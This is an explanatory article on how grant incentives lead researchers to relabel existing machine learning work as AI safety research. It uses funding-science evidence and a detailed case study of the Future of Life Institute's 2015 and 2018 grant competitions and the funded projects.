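# Relabeling existing machine learning research to fit AI safety funding calls

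## What relabeling is and why grant funding encourages it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Universities first received grants for it in 2015, through a competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a US charity. They were already doing a great deal of research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and some of that work dealt with errors and guarantees. An applicant could use the new funder's vocabulary to describe a project already under way and have a fair chance of winning.

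Relabeling means using a funder's terms to describe research that a group would have done anyway, without changing the research questions. Little is known about how often this happened in AI safety. The evidence on how researchers respond to funders is much better in other sciences, and most of what follows about incentives is based on that evidence.

Three other practices look like relabeling from the outside. Redirection is a real change in what a researcher works on, brought about by a grant, as when a group that used to tune translation software starts studying how chatbots mislead their users. Honest reframing is a new and accurate description of work that was always relevant to the funder's problem. It is also relabeling if the work would have gone ahead without the grant, but not if the group's old money had run out and the project would otherwise have stopped. Fraud requires a false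 statement, such as invented results or a hidden second grant for the same expenses, whereas every sentence in a relabeled proposal can be true.

### Relevance and additionality

A funder has to assess the relevance and additionality of any project. Relevance is how closely the work relates to the problem the funder wants solved, regardless of who would have paid for it. Additionality is the share of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. If a group writes five papers on a grant and would have written three of them anyway, additionality is 40 percent. The two vary independently, as four invented projects show.

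| | Would not have happened without the grant | Would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Bears on the problem** | A speech-recognition group hires a student to study whether chatbots hide mistakes from the people who rate them. | A group with four years of state money for proving that a drone's controller cannot fly into a wall spends the safety grant on the same proofs. |
| **Bears little on the problem** | A robotics laboratory starts a project on faster warehouse picking, with a page about safety in the introduction. | A team halfway through shrinking translation models to fit on phones adds "safe" to the title. |

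Relabeling belongs in the right-hand column. The drone proofs may be excellent and just what the funder wanted, but the grant added nothing unless the group spent the state money it freed on more work of the same kind. The warehouse project is a different sort of failure, because the grant did change the laboratory's work but the funder chose badly. A review panel can judge relevance, at least roughly, from the proposal. It can't observe additionality, which depends on what the applicants would have done without the grant, and the applicants themselves may not know that.

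### Three kinds of research with two descriptions

Relabeling is easiest when a paper can reasonably be described as either ordinary machine learning or safety research. This is especially true in three areas of machine learning, where researchers still dispute whether the work counts as safety research.

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual, shifted or chosen by an adversary. In a typical paper, researchers start with a classifier that sorts photographs into categories. They alter each test photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, choosing the alteration that most raises the classifier's error, and measure how far accuracy falls. They then retrain the classifier on altered photographs and report how much accuracy recovers. Most of the field considers this ordinary work on generalization, the long-standing problem of getting a model to perform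 well on data it has not seen. In a safety proposal, the researchers would describe the same experiment as a study of how systems fail in conditions their designers did not foresee.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property. For a classifier *f* and a photograph *x*, the property might be that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x′* whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount *ε*. A proof covers all of those images, whereas testing can cover only a sample. A typical paper presents an algorithm that completes such proofs faster, or for larger networks, and compares it with earlier algorithms on standard problems. Computer scientists were proving properties of programs and chips long before anyone funded AI safety, so a researcher can introduce the paper as the next step in that work, or can introduce the same paper by arguing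 that self-driving cars need guarantees.

Fairness research measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment of groups by automated decisions. Researchers typically take a model that predicts, say, whether a borrower will default. They compute how often it wrongly rejects reliable borrowers in each group, then add a constraint to training that brings those error rates together and report how much the constraint lowers overall accuracy. This is constrained statistical prediction with a legal and social motive. In a safety proposal, researchers present the unequal error rates as an example of a system optimizing the target its developers wrote down and neglecting something else they cared about.

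These safety descriptions are all sincere, so readers can tell little from a proposal's wording about whether the grant changed anything.

### The incentives

A simple calculation shows why a laboratory might prefer to relabel its current work. Suppose a grant is worth *G* to the laboratory, and moving to a new topic would cost it *c* in retraining, lost time and delayed papers, minus any benefits of the new topic. A proposal that relabels current work wins with probability *p*, one that really changes topic wins with probability *q*, and both take about the same effort to write. Changing topic has the higher expected value only if *q*(*G* − *c*) is greater than *pG*. With a grant worth $200,000 and a switching cost of $100,000, the new topic would have to more than double the chance of winning.

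The switching cost has the best evidence. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates it from the records of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own ideas, but the agency also issues targeted calls on narrow topics. For these calls, Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply related to the money offered and to the similarity between the topic and their earlier papers. When scientists pass up a generous call because it is far from their past work, their decision indicates roughly how large their switching cost is.

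Changing topics would be expensive for researchers. Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* equates a change of one standard deviation in topic similarity with a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding. Its example is a scientist whose latest project is a monkey trial of a Zika vaccine. The appendix plots three possible next projects, one standard deviation apart: a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a DNA vaccine against a simian virus, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. An outsider would call all three virology. The abstract of an earlier working paper, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, put the price of the same step at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits the dollar figure and adds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the expense.

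Similarity to past work also affects the decision to apply much more than the size of the award does. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's short note on the study, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile.

The cost of changing topics is probably lower for machine learning researchers than for the biomedical scientists Myers studied, but still well above zero. Myers attributes part of the cost to equipment, and single instruments in a biomedical laboratory often cost more than $100,000. A machine learning group can change topics with the computers it already has. He attributes the rest to specialized knowledge and scientists' own preferences about what to work on, which also apply to computer scientists.

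Small grants also encourage relabeling. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for the London School of Economics, Myers (2019) calculated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30 percent, a change common in his data. No common NIH grant is that large. He also knew of no grant meant just to let a laboratory change its focus; funders pay for results and expect applicants to cover the cost of preparing to produce them. An award that pays for only one doctoral student and some computing time leaves a professor with the same expertise, code and half-finished papers. In the arithmetic above, if *c* exceeds *G*, redirection is not worthwhile even for a laboratory certain to win, so the laboratory either relabels or does not apply.

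Funders could reasonably accept relabeling. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of what makes publications influential, warns that targeted funding could lead to less influential research if it draws researchers away from familiar areas. It also cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to give resources to people already working on it. A funder who follows that advice gets experienced researchers but pays for some work that would have happened anyway, though extra students and computing time may still produce papers that nobody would otherwise have written.

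The probabilities *p* and *q* depend on reviewers, who judge proposals mainly by their text. If a relabeled proposal reads as well as one for a new line of work, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the laboratory has no financial reason to pay *c*. The relabeled proposal may even read better, since the laboratory already has preliminary results to show. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation between promotional language in proposals and better funding outcomes, though this does not establish whether the language caused those outcomes.

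It is hard to measure how much a project's description can change while its research stays the same, but a 2025 episode at the NIH allows an approximation. The agency told its staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing awards through the change. The NIH assigns projects to spending categories with software that reads their titles and summaries. Among continuing projects in its category for minority health, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although these projects also kept their funding. Blinded reviewers assessed a random 50 of the projects that had lost both the name and the category, and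 judged that 42 had met the category's definition the year before.

Here the funder required applicants to remove words, whereas in relabeling applicants add them to win funding. The gap between text and work is the same, though, and the study's second finding is closer to relabeling. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of new NIH awards containing at least one of 235 terms that the agency later screened for rose from 6.4 to 15.8 percent, and it rose among the same investigators. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the vocabulary reflects when a proposal was written more than what kind of research it describes. They also cite earlier studies of the US National Science Foundation, where requiring proposals to state their "broader impacts" produced formulaic statements about participation. They caution that one cannot tell from an edited summary whether the research changed too, and when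 reviewers compared old and new versions of 70 summaries, they found that 49 had recast their aims concerning the population.

*Science under Threat?* (2026) examines how economics working papers changed after a federal ban on certain words in grant documents and agency communications. Use of those words fell even in papers that acknowledged no federal money, which the study attributes to self-censorship. Because this drop does not show whether fewer papers covered a subject, the study also classifies papers by topic. Detecting relabeling in AI safety likewise requires measuring both the words papers use and their topics.

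Unsettled field boundaries raise *p* further. Reviewers in an established specialty know its open problems and can tell when an applicant comes from outside. A new field has few such reviewers, so its funders recruit them from neighboring fields, often the ones the applicants come from. Without shared expectations about what belongs in the field, funders have to rely on a scope clause, the sentence in a funding call that defines which work is eligible. A robustness paper already qualifies under a broad clause, but a narrow one may exclude work that would have proved useful, and nobody can yet identify that work with much confidence.

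### What researchers do when the money has a theme

For *The Art of Getting Funded* (Laudel, 2006), the sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made researchers more dependent on outside grants. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research, and Laudel found that these adaptations affected the content of the research. The strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Her later overview, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), sorts the responses into four kinds: changing the resource environment, acquiring resources, using them, and adapting the content of research. Relabeling would count as acquiring resources, and redirection counts as adapting content.

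*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, which compares two groups of Danish biomedical researchers at one university, gives a similar account. The researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their work as funding concentrated on fewer specialties. Interviews like these show that the pressure is real, but they are weaker evidence of how often researchers respond by changing only their wording, because people have some reason not to volunteer that.

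Other studies use publication records to test whether research changes direction after a targeted grant. Myers, whose study has the strongest design, compared NIH applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget constraints, so the grant was the main difference between winners and losers. Winners published more, and their work was closer to the aims of the call. This is direct evidence that targeted grants change more than how research is described, although both effects faded after four to five years.

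British data show the same return to old interests. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched researchers on thematic grants with comparable researchers who had proposed their own aims. The sample included 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience. The thematic group shifted topics more during the grant, but both groups tended to drift back to their earlier topics when the funding ended. The study identified topics from citation patterns, which a change of vocabulary would not easily affect.

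Evidence from Sweden is more awkward for funders. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and found that applicants' papers moved toward the call's topic at a similar rate whether the applicants won or lost. An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), reports the size of this shift for 21 calls between 2011 and 2018. Over five years, the similarity of applicants' papers to the call rose by 12.3 percent of a standard deviation more than it did for matched scientists who had not applied. For rejected applicants alone, the figure was 11.6 percent, and the difference between winners and losers was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

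Mancuso and Broström think that preparing an application gives scientists ideas and contacts that they use whether or not they are funded. They concede that some applicants may have proposed research already in progress, though they expect this to happen less with a targeted call than with an open one. In their view, a grant for such research works rather like a prize, rewarding people for already working on the right topic. Their method also cannot rule out that applicants changed only their wording. They compared the text of published papers with the text of the call, so applicants who used the funder's vocabulary in their papers would appear to have moved toward its topic even if their research questions had stayed the same.

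The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) report *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence in Norway and Switzerland that targeted grants produce larger or more abrupt shifts in research than open ones. Papers that acknowledge a targeted grant do have a more distinctive topical focus, but the same researchers' wider output changes only gradually. Scientists would produce this pattern if they credited the grant in whichever of their papers happened to fit, but also if they used it for a small, sincere side project.

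Even a clear mismatch between a proposal and the papers that follow it is poor evidence of relabeling. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that research often changes direction between grant and publication. Some changes followed a failed experiment or a chance finding, and in several cases an institution had moved its malaria researchers onto COVID. It is better to compare the proposal with what the applicants were publishing before they applied.

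## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition and its 2017 review

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organization founded in 2014, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute's press release naming the grant winners, Musk said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were calling safety important.

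The institute opened a competition for about $6 million of the gift. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes it as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. GiveWell published this account on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which it had created with the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely and added $1,186,000 to the funds. It later became a large funder of AI safety research and now operates as Coefficient Giving.

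### The wording of the call

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the full text of the call, set a broad scope. It limited the competition to research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. As a rule of thumb, any project with that focus was eligible, even if the call did not list its topic. The computer science examples were verification, validity (ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways), security against manipulation, and human control of systems already in operation. A group that had spent years on verification could therefore find its specialty on the list.

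The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. It also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions were "likely to be important first steps" toward solving long-term ones. Reviewers had little basis for rejecting a claim that a project was such a step, because nobody knew how advanced systems would work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the GiveWell account that it was too early to be confident about which research directions would prove relevant.

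Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were confused about which types of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this was somewhat natural for such a new topic. The confusion could deter careful applicants as easily as it could encourage opportunistic ones, but it suggests that the call gave reviewers and applicants no shared idea of what was ineligible.

The institute tried to exclude research that other funders would support. In its call for proposals, it wrote that the competition should "complement, not supplement, conventional funding" and that it wanted to support work that would otherwise not happen for lack of money. It expected that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory. The institute was in effect requiring additionality, though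 it did not use the term and allowed for "inevitable overlaps".

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) answers an imaginary applicant who hopes to repackage a "usual, relatively mainstream AI research program" for the competition. The institute replied that it was very sensitive to "fishing for money", meaning recasting existing research to make it appear to fit the theme. It would not fund such proposals, and if it funded one by mistake, it would not renew the grant. The page is dated December 2015 and refers to the first round of review in the past tense, so the institute edited at least part of it after applications had closed, and applicants may not have seen the warning in time. Even so, the institute had described the problem in writing more than a year before Open Philanthropy did.

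To enforce the rule, reviewers would have had to know what each applicant was already doing. The institute collected much of this information by requiring each full proposal to include a short statement of how the project fitted into the applicant's present research, a list of all current and pending funding for senior staff, and a complete list of publications. A diligent reviewer could have compared the plan with the applicant's recent papers.

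However, the Future of Life Institute's eight criteria for scoring proposals included feasibility in the time available, likelihood of success and the team's qualifications for the topic, all of which favor a project close to an applicant's current work. The criteria did not include whether the work would go ahead without the grant. The institute did not require previous publications on the topic because it wanted researchers to enter new areas, but a newcomer still had to compete with people who had published on it.

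Annual renewal was a weak safeguard too. The institute planned to renew multi-year grants if the reports showed satisfactory progress and the work remained "consistent with the spirit of the original proposal". A group that had proposed its existing research and then carried on with it would qualify for renewal.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Applicants had only 38 days to submit initial proposals, from the call's release on January 22 to the March 1 deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). An initial proposal for a research project consisted of a 300- to 500-word summary, a rough budget and a curriculum vitae. This was easy for anyone who already had a project, and probably harder for a group that had to think of a new one.

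The response surprised the Future of Life Institute (2015), which reported at the end of March that it had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Outside experts, mostly professors of AI, law and economics with some reviewers from industry, screened the applications, and the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by May 17. A panel met in late June to rank the full proposals, and on July 1 the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight of all applicants and about half of those who reached the second round.

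Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel before Open Philanthropy had committed any money. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that he argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. One well-informed reviewer could apparently change much of the shortlist, which suggests that the panel had no settled view of what good safety research looked like.

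By May, Open Philanthropy had concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and it told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. It eventually contributed $1,186,000, which brought the total to about $7 million and can appear in a list of grants under either organization's name. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists $7.1 million awarded and $105 million requested. The institute's later archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients and does not explain the difference.

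### Why the grants were so small

The call advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This advice came from the AI experts who had reviewed the initial proposals. Open Philanthropy's advisers heard complaints about a decision to lower the average grant to fund more projects.

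According to the Future of Life Institute press release, a research center at Oxford received $1.5 million, and four conferences and training programs received about $449,000 between them. If these five are among the 37, the remaining 32 projects shared a little over $5 million, an average of about $160,000 each. Over three years, that is about $53,000 a year. Open Philanthropy put the average at around $60,000 a year and noted that many of the projects lasted three years. It was "somewhat surprised" by how little they cost, and would have expected a single graduate student to cost more.

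Musk's conditions may have reduced the yearly amounts further. He required the institute to pay out his money at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants usually asked for equal sums each year, so projects lasting only one or two years would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy therefore asked some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, helped design budgets for several projects.

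Grants of this size gave a laboratory little reason to change direction. At the $100,000 switching cost assumed earlier, a new topic would have to multiply the chance of winning a $160,000 grant by about 2.7 to justify the change. For a grant below $100,000, which is what the institute advised finalists to request, no improvement in the odds would be enough. The $100,000 figure is invented, and a theorist's switching cost may be close to zero, but whatever the exact figure, a smaller grant gives less reason to switch.

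The institute also scored proposals by expected impact per dollar and encouraged tight budgets. If a government agency already pays for a group's students, software and computers, the group can promise several papers for $60,000 a year. A group starting a new line of work would have to request the full cost and would look expensive by comparison.

The institute also issued its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which it could cut or end at each annual review. Open Philanthropy concluded from grantees' comments that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan work and hire people. A professor moving into a new field usually needs a doctoral student for several years, and a one-year award makes it hard to promise the student funding for that long.

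The competition may have lost some good applicants. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because of the long proposals and small budgets, though they stayed. Other proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong, from leading institutions, were withdrawn between the rounds. Open Philanthropy did not ask those applicants why they withdrew, but it suspected that budget pressure was one reason, and that this might partly explain why deep learning, the approach behind most recent progress in AI, was underrepresented among the winners.

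A small budget is not a sign of relabeling, because $60,000 can pay for a real piece of new work by someone who already has a salary. The call allowed grantees to spend money on summer salaries, relief from teaching, workshops or help with writing a book.

### Open Philanthropy's view in August 2015

In the August 2015 GiveWell account of its grant, Open Philanthropy said it was "fairly likely" that some of the winning projects would have received money from elsewhere without the competition. It acknowledged that this reduced the grant's expected effect on research output, but did not consider it a major concern.

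Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, it was far from clear that most of the projects would have found other funding. Second, Open Philanthropy wanted the competition as a whole to succeed, and feared that talented applicants who were turned away would lose interest in AI safety. On this view, a grant could be worthwhile even if another funder would have supported the research, because the grant would connect the researcher to the new field.

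Open Philanthropy's standard was looser than the institute's. The institute had told applicants that a suitable project would generally be unsuitable for conventional funders, while Open Philanthropy expected some of the winners to be suitable for conventional funders too and was content to fund them.

The possibility that Open Philanthropy discussed in 2015 also differs from relabeling. A researcher may devise a new safety project and win grants for it from two funders. The first grant then adds little, but nobody has disguised old work as new. Open Philanthropy named a larger risk, that the research might not contribute usefully to AI safety, but it attributed this to the field's immaturity and did not suggest that applicants were misdescribing their work.

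Overall, Open Philanthropy was "very impressed" by the applicants and pleased with the panel's decisions. Its staff disclosed personal ties to the competition. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, for example, and several others were friends or former colleagues of staff. Staff also reported some difficulties in working with the institute, which was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also informing it about the quality of the proposals. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong initial proposals than the institute's poll of reviewers had led it to expect.

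### The statement of April 2017

By April 2017 the projects had been running for about a year and a half. Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute administer the competition, had become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy's update on the grant ends with a short list of lessons, and the first is about relabeling. Open Philanthropy wrote there that it had become "somewhat more concerned" that some proposals might be about safety in name only, with the money going to "other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway" rather than to attempts to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability.

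This sentence is the main documentary evidence that a funder of AI safety suspected relabeling, and it is cautious. Open Philanthropy reported only that its level of concern about the possibility had changed. It did not allege that any of the 37 projects fitted the description, estimate how many might, or accuse any applicant of bad faith. It also did not explain why its concern had changed. The statement appears among lessons learned since making the grant, so experience with these projects is a natural explanation, but Open Philanthropy was also considering other AI safety grants by then and may have drawn on those.

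Open Philanthropy explained that it mostly avoided identifying specific projects in the update so that it could give rough impressions without unwarranted damage to anyone's reputation. It would presumably have left out names whether or not it had particular projects in mind, so their absence is not evidence either way.

The concern is also narrower than relabeling in general, because it is about work with both low additionality and low relevance. It does not cover a laboratory that used the grant to continue existing work on an open problem in AI reliability. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had accepted some loss of additionality with little regret, and it did not withdraw that acceptance in the 2017 sentence.

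### How Open Philanthropy sorted the projects

Elsewhere in the update, Open Philanthropy divided many of the projects into groups and commented on each group. For some groups, it judged whether the work would have happened without the competition.

| Group | Projects | Would the work have happened anyway? | Open Philanthropy's other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgment | Dewey considered these particularly likely to be beneficial |
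| Promising | 9 | Unlikely | It might have funded these itself |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some | It would probably not have funded these itself |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely that the grantees would have pursued similar projects | Association with the other projects may have had minor benefits |
| Training programs | 2 | No judgment | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both programs separately |

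Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of them took an interest in the risks of advanced AI before most universities did. The two training grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to SPARC, a summer program that the center ran.

The group sizes add up to 29, but Open Philanthropy did not state whether the groups overlap. A policy project by an effective altruist organization, for example, could belong to two. At least eight of the 37 projects therefore fall outside every group, and more do if any groups overlap. Some of these may be the academic projects that prompted the concern about nominal safety work, but they may equally be projects that Open Philanthropy found unremarkable or had not examined closely enough to judge.

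The nine promising projects, about a quarter of the total, were the only ones that Open Philanthropy said would probably not have happened without the competition. It gave no opinion on many of the others, so they would not necessarily have happened anyway.

Open Philanthropy's doubts about additionality concerned policy projects and grantees from the effective altruism community. An organization founded to study the risks of advanced AI has no need to disguise its work as safety research, but it might have done a similar project with other donations, in which case the grant paid for relevant work but added little to the total. The problem of funding work that would have happened anyway was therefore not confined to academic machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to the effective altruism community or knew many people in it, which makes their doubts about those eight grants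 somewhat more persuasive than the same doubts from a rival.

These judgments are all tentative. Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and described its confidence in several of its assessments as low. Dewey had helped to run the competition he was assessing, and the institute's staff reviewed the update before publication. Open Philanthropy did not report interviewing the grantees about what they would have done without the grants.

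The update also estimates which projects would have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy's contribution. About eight of the 37 had been "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first annual reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the institute might have cut other grants to fund some of the eight. It also doesn't measure additionality in research, since the applicants who lost out might have done the same work with other money.

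### The benefits that Open Philanthropy reported

Open Philanthropy had made the grant mainly to help the field grow, so it did not judge the competition only by the additional research it produced. It believed the competition had led AI researchers in neighboring fields to consider how they could contribute to safety, made the subject more respectable, and opened lines of research that others could develop. As a rough measure of how many researchers had encountered safety ideas, it cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended.

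These totals are consistent with either account of what the grants did, since a group that continued its old research under a new description would also have published papers and gone to workshops. Open Philanthropy did not estimate how many of the 43 papers the same people would have written without the competition, so the totals don't show how much it added. Open Philanthropy's claim was about exposure, and the workshop figure is more useful for judging that. A professor who relabeled a project might still have found a new research question during two days at a safety workshop.

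Open Philanthropy also described some possible effects outside the competition. The grants supported a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy considered the workshop good for the field. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley and one of the grantees, persuaded the National Science Foundation to include language similar to the institute's in a call for proposals. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, but Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the competition had played any part. It also thought a DARPA program on explainable AI might be related, but had no specific evidence of a connection.

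It judged its effect on these wider benefits to be relatively small, because the competition would have gone ahead without its money. Lempel believed the results had justified the funding, but was less confident that they had justified the substantial time he spent.

### The 2018 round

The institute opened a second competition in December 2017, eight months after the update, with a narrower scope. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) restricted the call to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was "a necessary stepping stone toward safe and beneficial AGI". In 2015, a project on making present-day systems more robust had been eligible without any such explanation.

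| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| **Eligible research** | Any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial | Work on AGI, or a necessary step toward safe AGI |
| **Advertised project grants** | About $100,000 to $500,000 | About $50,000 to $400,000 |
| **Applications** | About 300 | 181 |
| **Money requested** | $105 million | $47 million |
| **Money awarded** | About $7 million | $2 million |
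| **Grants** | 37 | 10 |

The 2018 application figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Applications may have fallen because the call was narrower, but smaller grants and the arrival of other funders could also explain the drop. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, confirmed that the narrowing was intentional. In Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018), she contrasted the "diverse set of topics" in the first round with a second that was "more narrowly focused on research in AGI safety and strategy".

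The institute explained the narrower scope in its new call, saying that many new groups and funders had entered the field since 2015 and that most of them concentrated on short-term problems, leaving few resources for AGI. It had also announced in the original 2015 call that later competitions would probably focus on whichever areas proved most successful, so some narrowing was already likely two years before Open Philanthropy's update. The new clause could also be read as an answer to the concern about nominal safety work in that update, which the institute's staff reviewed before it appeared. According to its description of the grant, Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $100,000, mainly to help it run a call for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. But neither organization linked the update to the narrower scope.

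Other parts of the competition hardly changed. The institute repeated its warning about "fishing for money" word for word and again asked applicants to state how the project fit their current research. The ten grants averaged $200,000 over three years, or about $67,000 a year, so they gave a laboratory little more reason to change direction than the earlier ones had. The new clause did make relabeling harder, because an applicant with an ordinary robustness project now had to connect it to AGI. But a paragraph in the proposal could still do this, and the reviewers had to decide whether to believe it.

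## Funded projects of 2015 compared with their authors' earlier work

Open Philanthropy named no projects when it raised its concern in 2017, but the Future of Life Institute had published summaries of all 37 and added grantees' progress reports in 2016. Readers can use these to compare some of the funded research with the same people's earlier work. Four of the five projects compared below are in areas where a paper can be presented as either ordinary AI research or safety research. The fifth, led by Stuart Russell, is a contrast because it addressed a safety question from the outset.

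There is less evidence about the researchers' earlier work than about the grants. It comes mainly from their own descriptions in abstracts, progress reports and interviews. These descriptions can show that a group already had a certain tool or line of research, but they cannot rule out that a question which looks new in 2016 had appeared in one of the group's papers from 2012 to 2014.

A project is a continuation if the group kept its question and methods, and a new line if the group took up a different question for whatever reason. It counts as redirected only if there is also evidence that the grant caused the change, and the public record contains no such evidence for any of the five projects.

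| Lead researcher | Grant | Safety claim in the abstract | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| André Platzer | $200,000 | Mathematical proofs can assure the safety of cars, aircraft and robots that use AI | Continuation in the first year | High |
| Stefano Ermon | $250,000 | Autonomous agents need probability estimates of guaranteed accuracy | Continuation | Moderate |
| Thomas Dietterich | $200,000 | Systems that notice the unforeseen can act cautiously and ask for help | Part continuation, part new line | Moderate |
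| Manuela Veloso | $200,000 | People can question and correct robots that explain themselves | New line on existing robots | Moderate |
| Stuart Russell | $342,727 | Systems need to learn what people want, because a wrong objective can do harm | New line, under way before the award | Moderate |

### Proofs about moving machines

Platzer, then at Carnegie Mellon University, studied systems in which software controls something that moves. He had already built KeYmaera, a program that helps people prove such systems safe. In his abstract, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016), he openly proposed to advance this tool to handle systems with more AI in them. He had used KeYmaera to analyze ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that he described as AI-intensive, and he wanted to reduce the effort such an analysis takes.

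For example, a user of the tool might want to prove that a car will stop before it hits an obstacle. The car is moving at speed *v*, the obstacle is at distance *d*, and the brakes slow the car at rate *b*. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so it is safe as long as *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d*. At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, it needs 40 meters. The user proves that if the condition holds now, it will still hold after any decision the controller makes and the motion that follows. The condition therefore always holds if it holds at the start, whatever the car's initial speed and distance.

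The one paper in Platzer's first-year list is "A logic of proofs for differential dynamic logic", by Nathan Fulton and Platzer. Proofs about real aircraft have a great many steps, and the paper gives a way to record a whole proof as an object that a separate program can check. The proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, the formal language that KeYmaera uses for claims about decisions and motion together. The group also made the prover faster by letting it replace part of a long formula with an equivalent expression without reworking the rest.

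These improvements help with any system the tool can model, whether or not it contains AI. In the progress report, the group connected them to AI by arguing that the ACAS X analysis had shown a need for faster reasoning, and that a stored proof is a permanent explanation of why people believe a system is safe. The group left building models of AI-based systems to the second year.

The timing also suggests that the project continued earlier research. Most projects were due to start by September 2015, and Fulton presented the paper at a conference in mid-January 2016. Conferences usually select papers months ahead, so much of the work was probably under way when the grant began.

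The later years are harder to classify. Creighton (2018), in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, interviewed Platzer about KeYmaera X, which his team had rebuilt essentially from scratch. A mistake in any of about 66,000 lines of the old version's code could have made a proof wrong, and the rebuild reduced this critical part to 2,000 lines. Platzer next planned to have a system switch between several models of the world, since a driver cannot know whether the car ahead is looking for a parking space or about to change lanes. Platzer's CV also lists Fulton's 2018 doctoral thesis, "Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems". The group may have moved closer to AI as the grant went on, but Fulton had joined it in 2013, and it is hard to tell from a thesis title what prompted the work.

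The group credited the grant with major contributions to KeYmaera X, including the first public release of its source code, and expected the improvements to be a "spring-board" for its later verification work. If that is right, the grant made a real contribution to an existing program.

The institute also gave $100,813 to Alex Aiken of Stanford University, who proposed to write standard algorithms for reasoning about probability and prove the code correct. The Future of Life Institute's page *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* lists no publications, so his project cannot be compared with his earlier work, though he may have published papers from the project.

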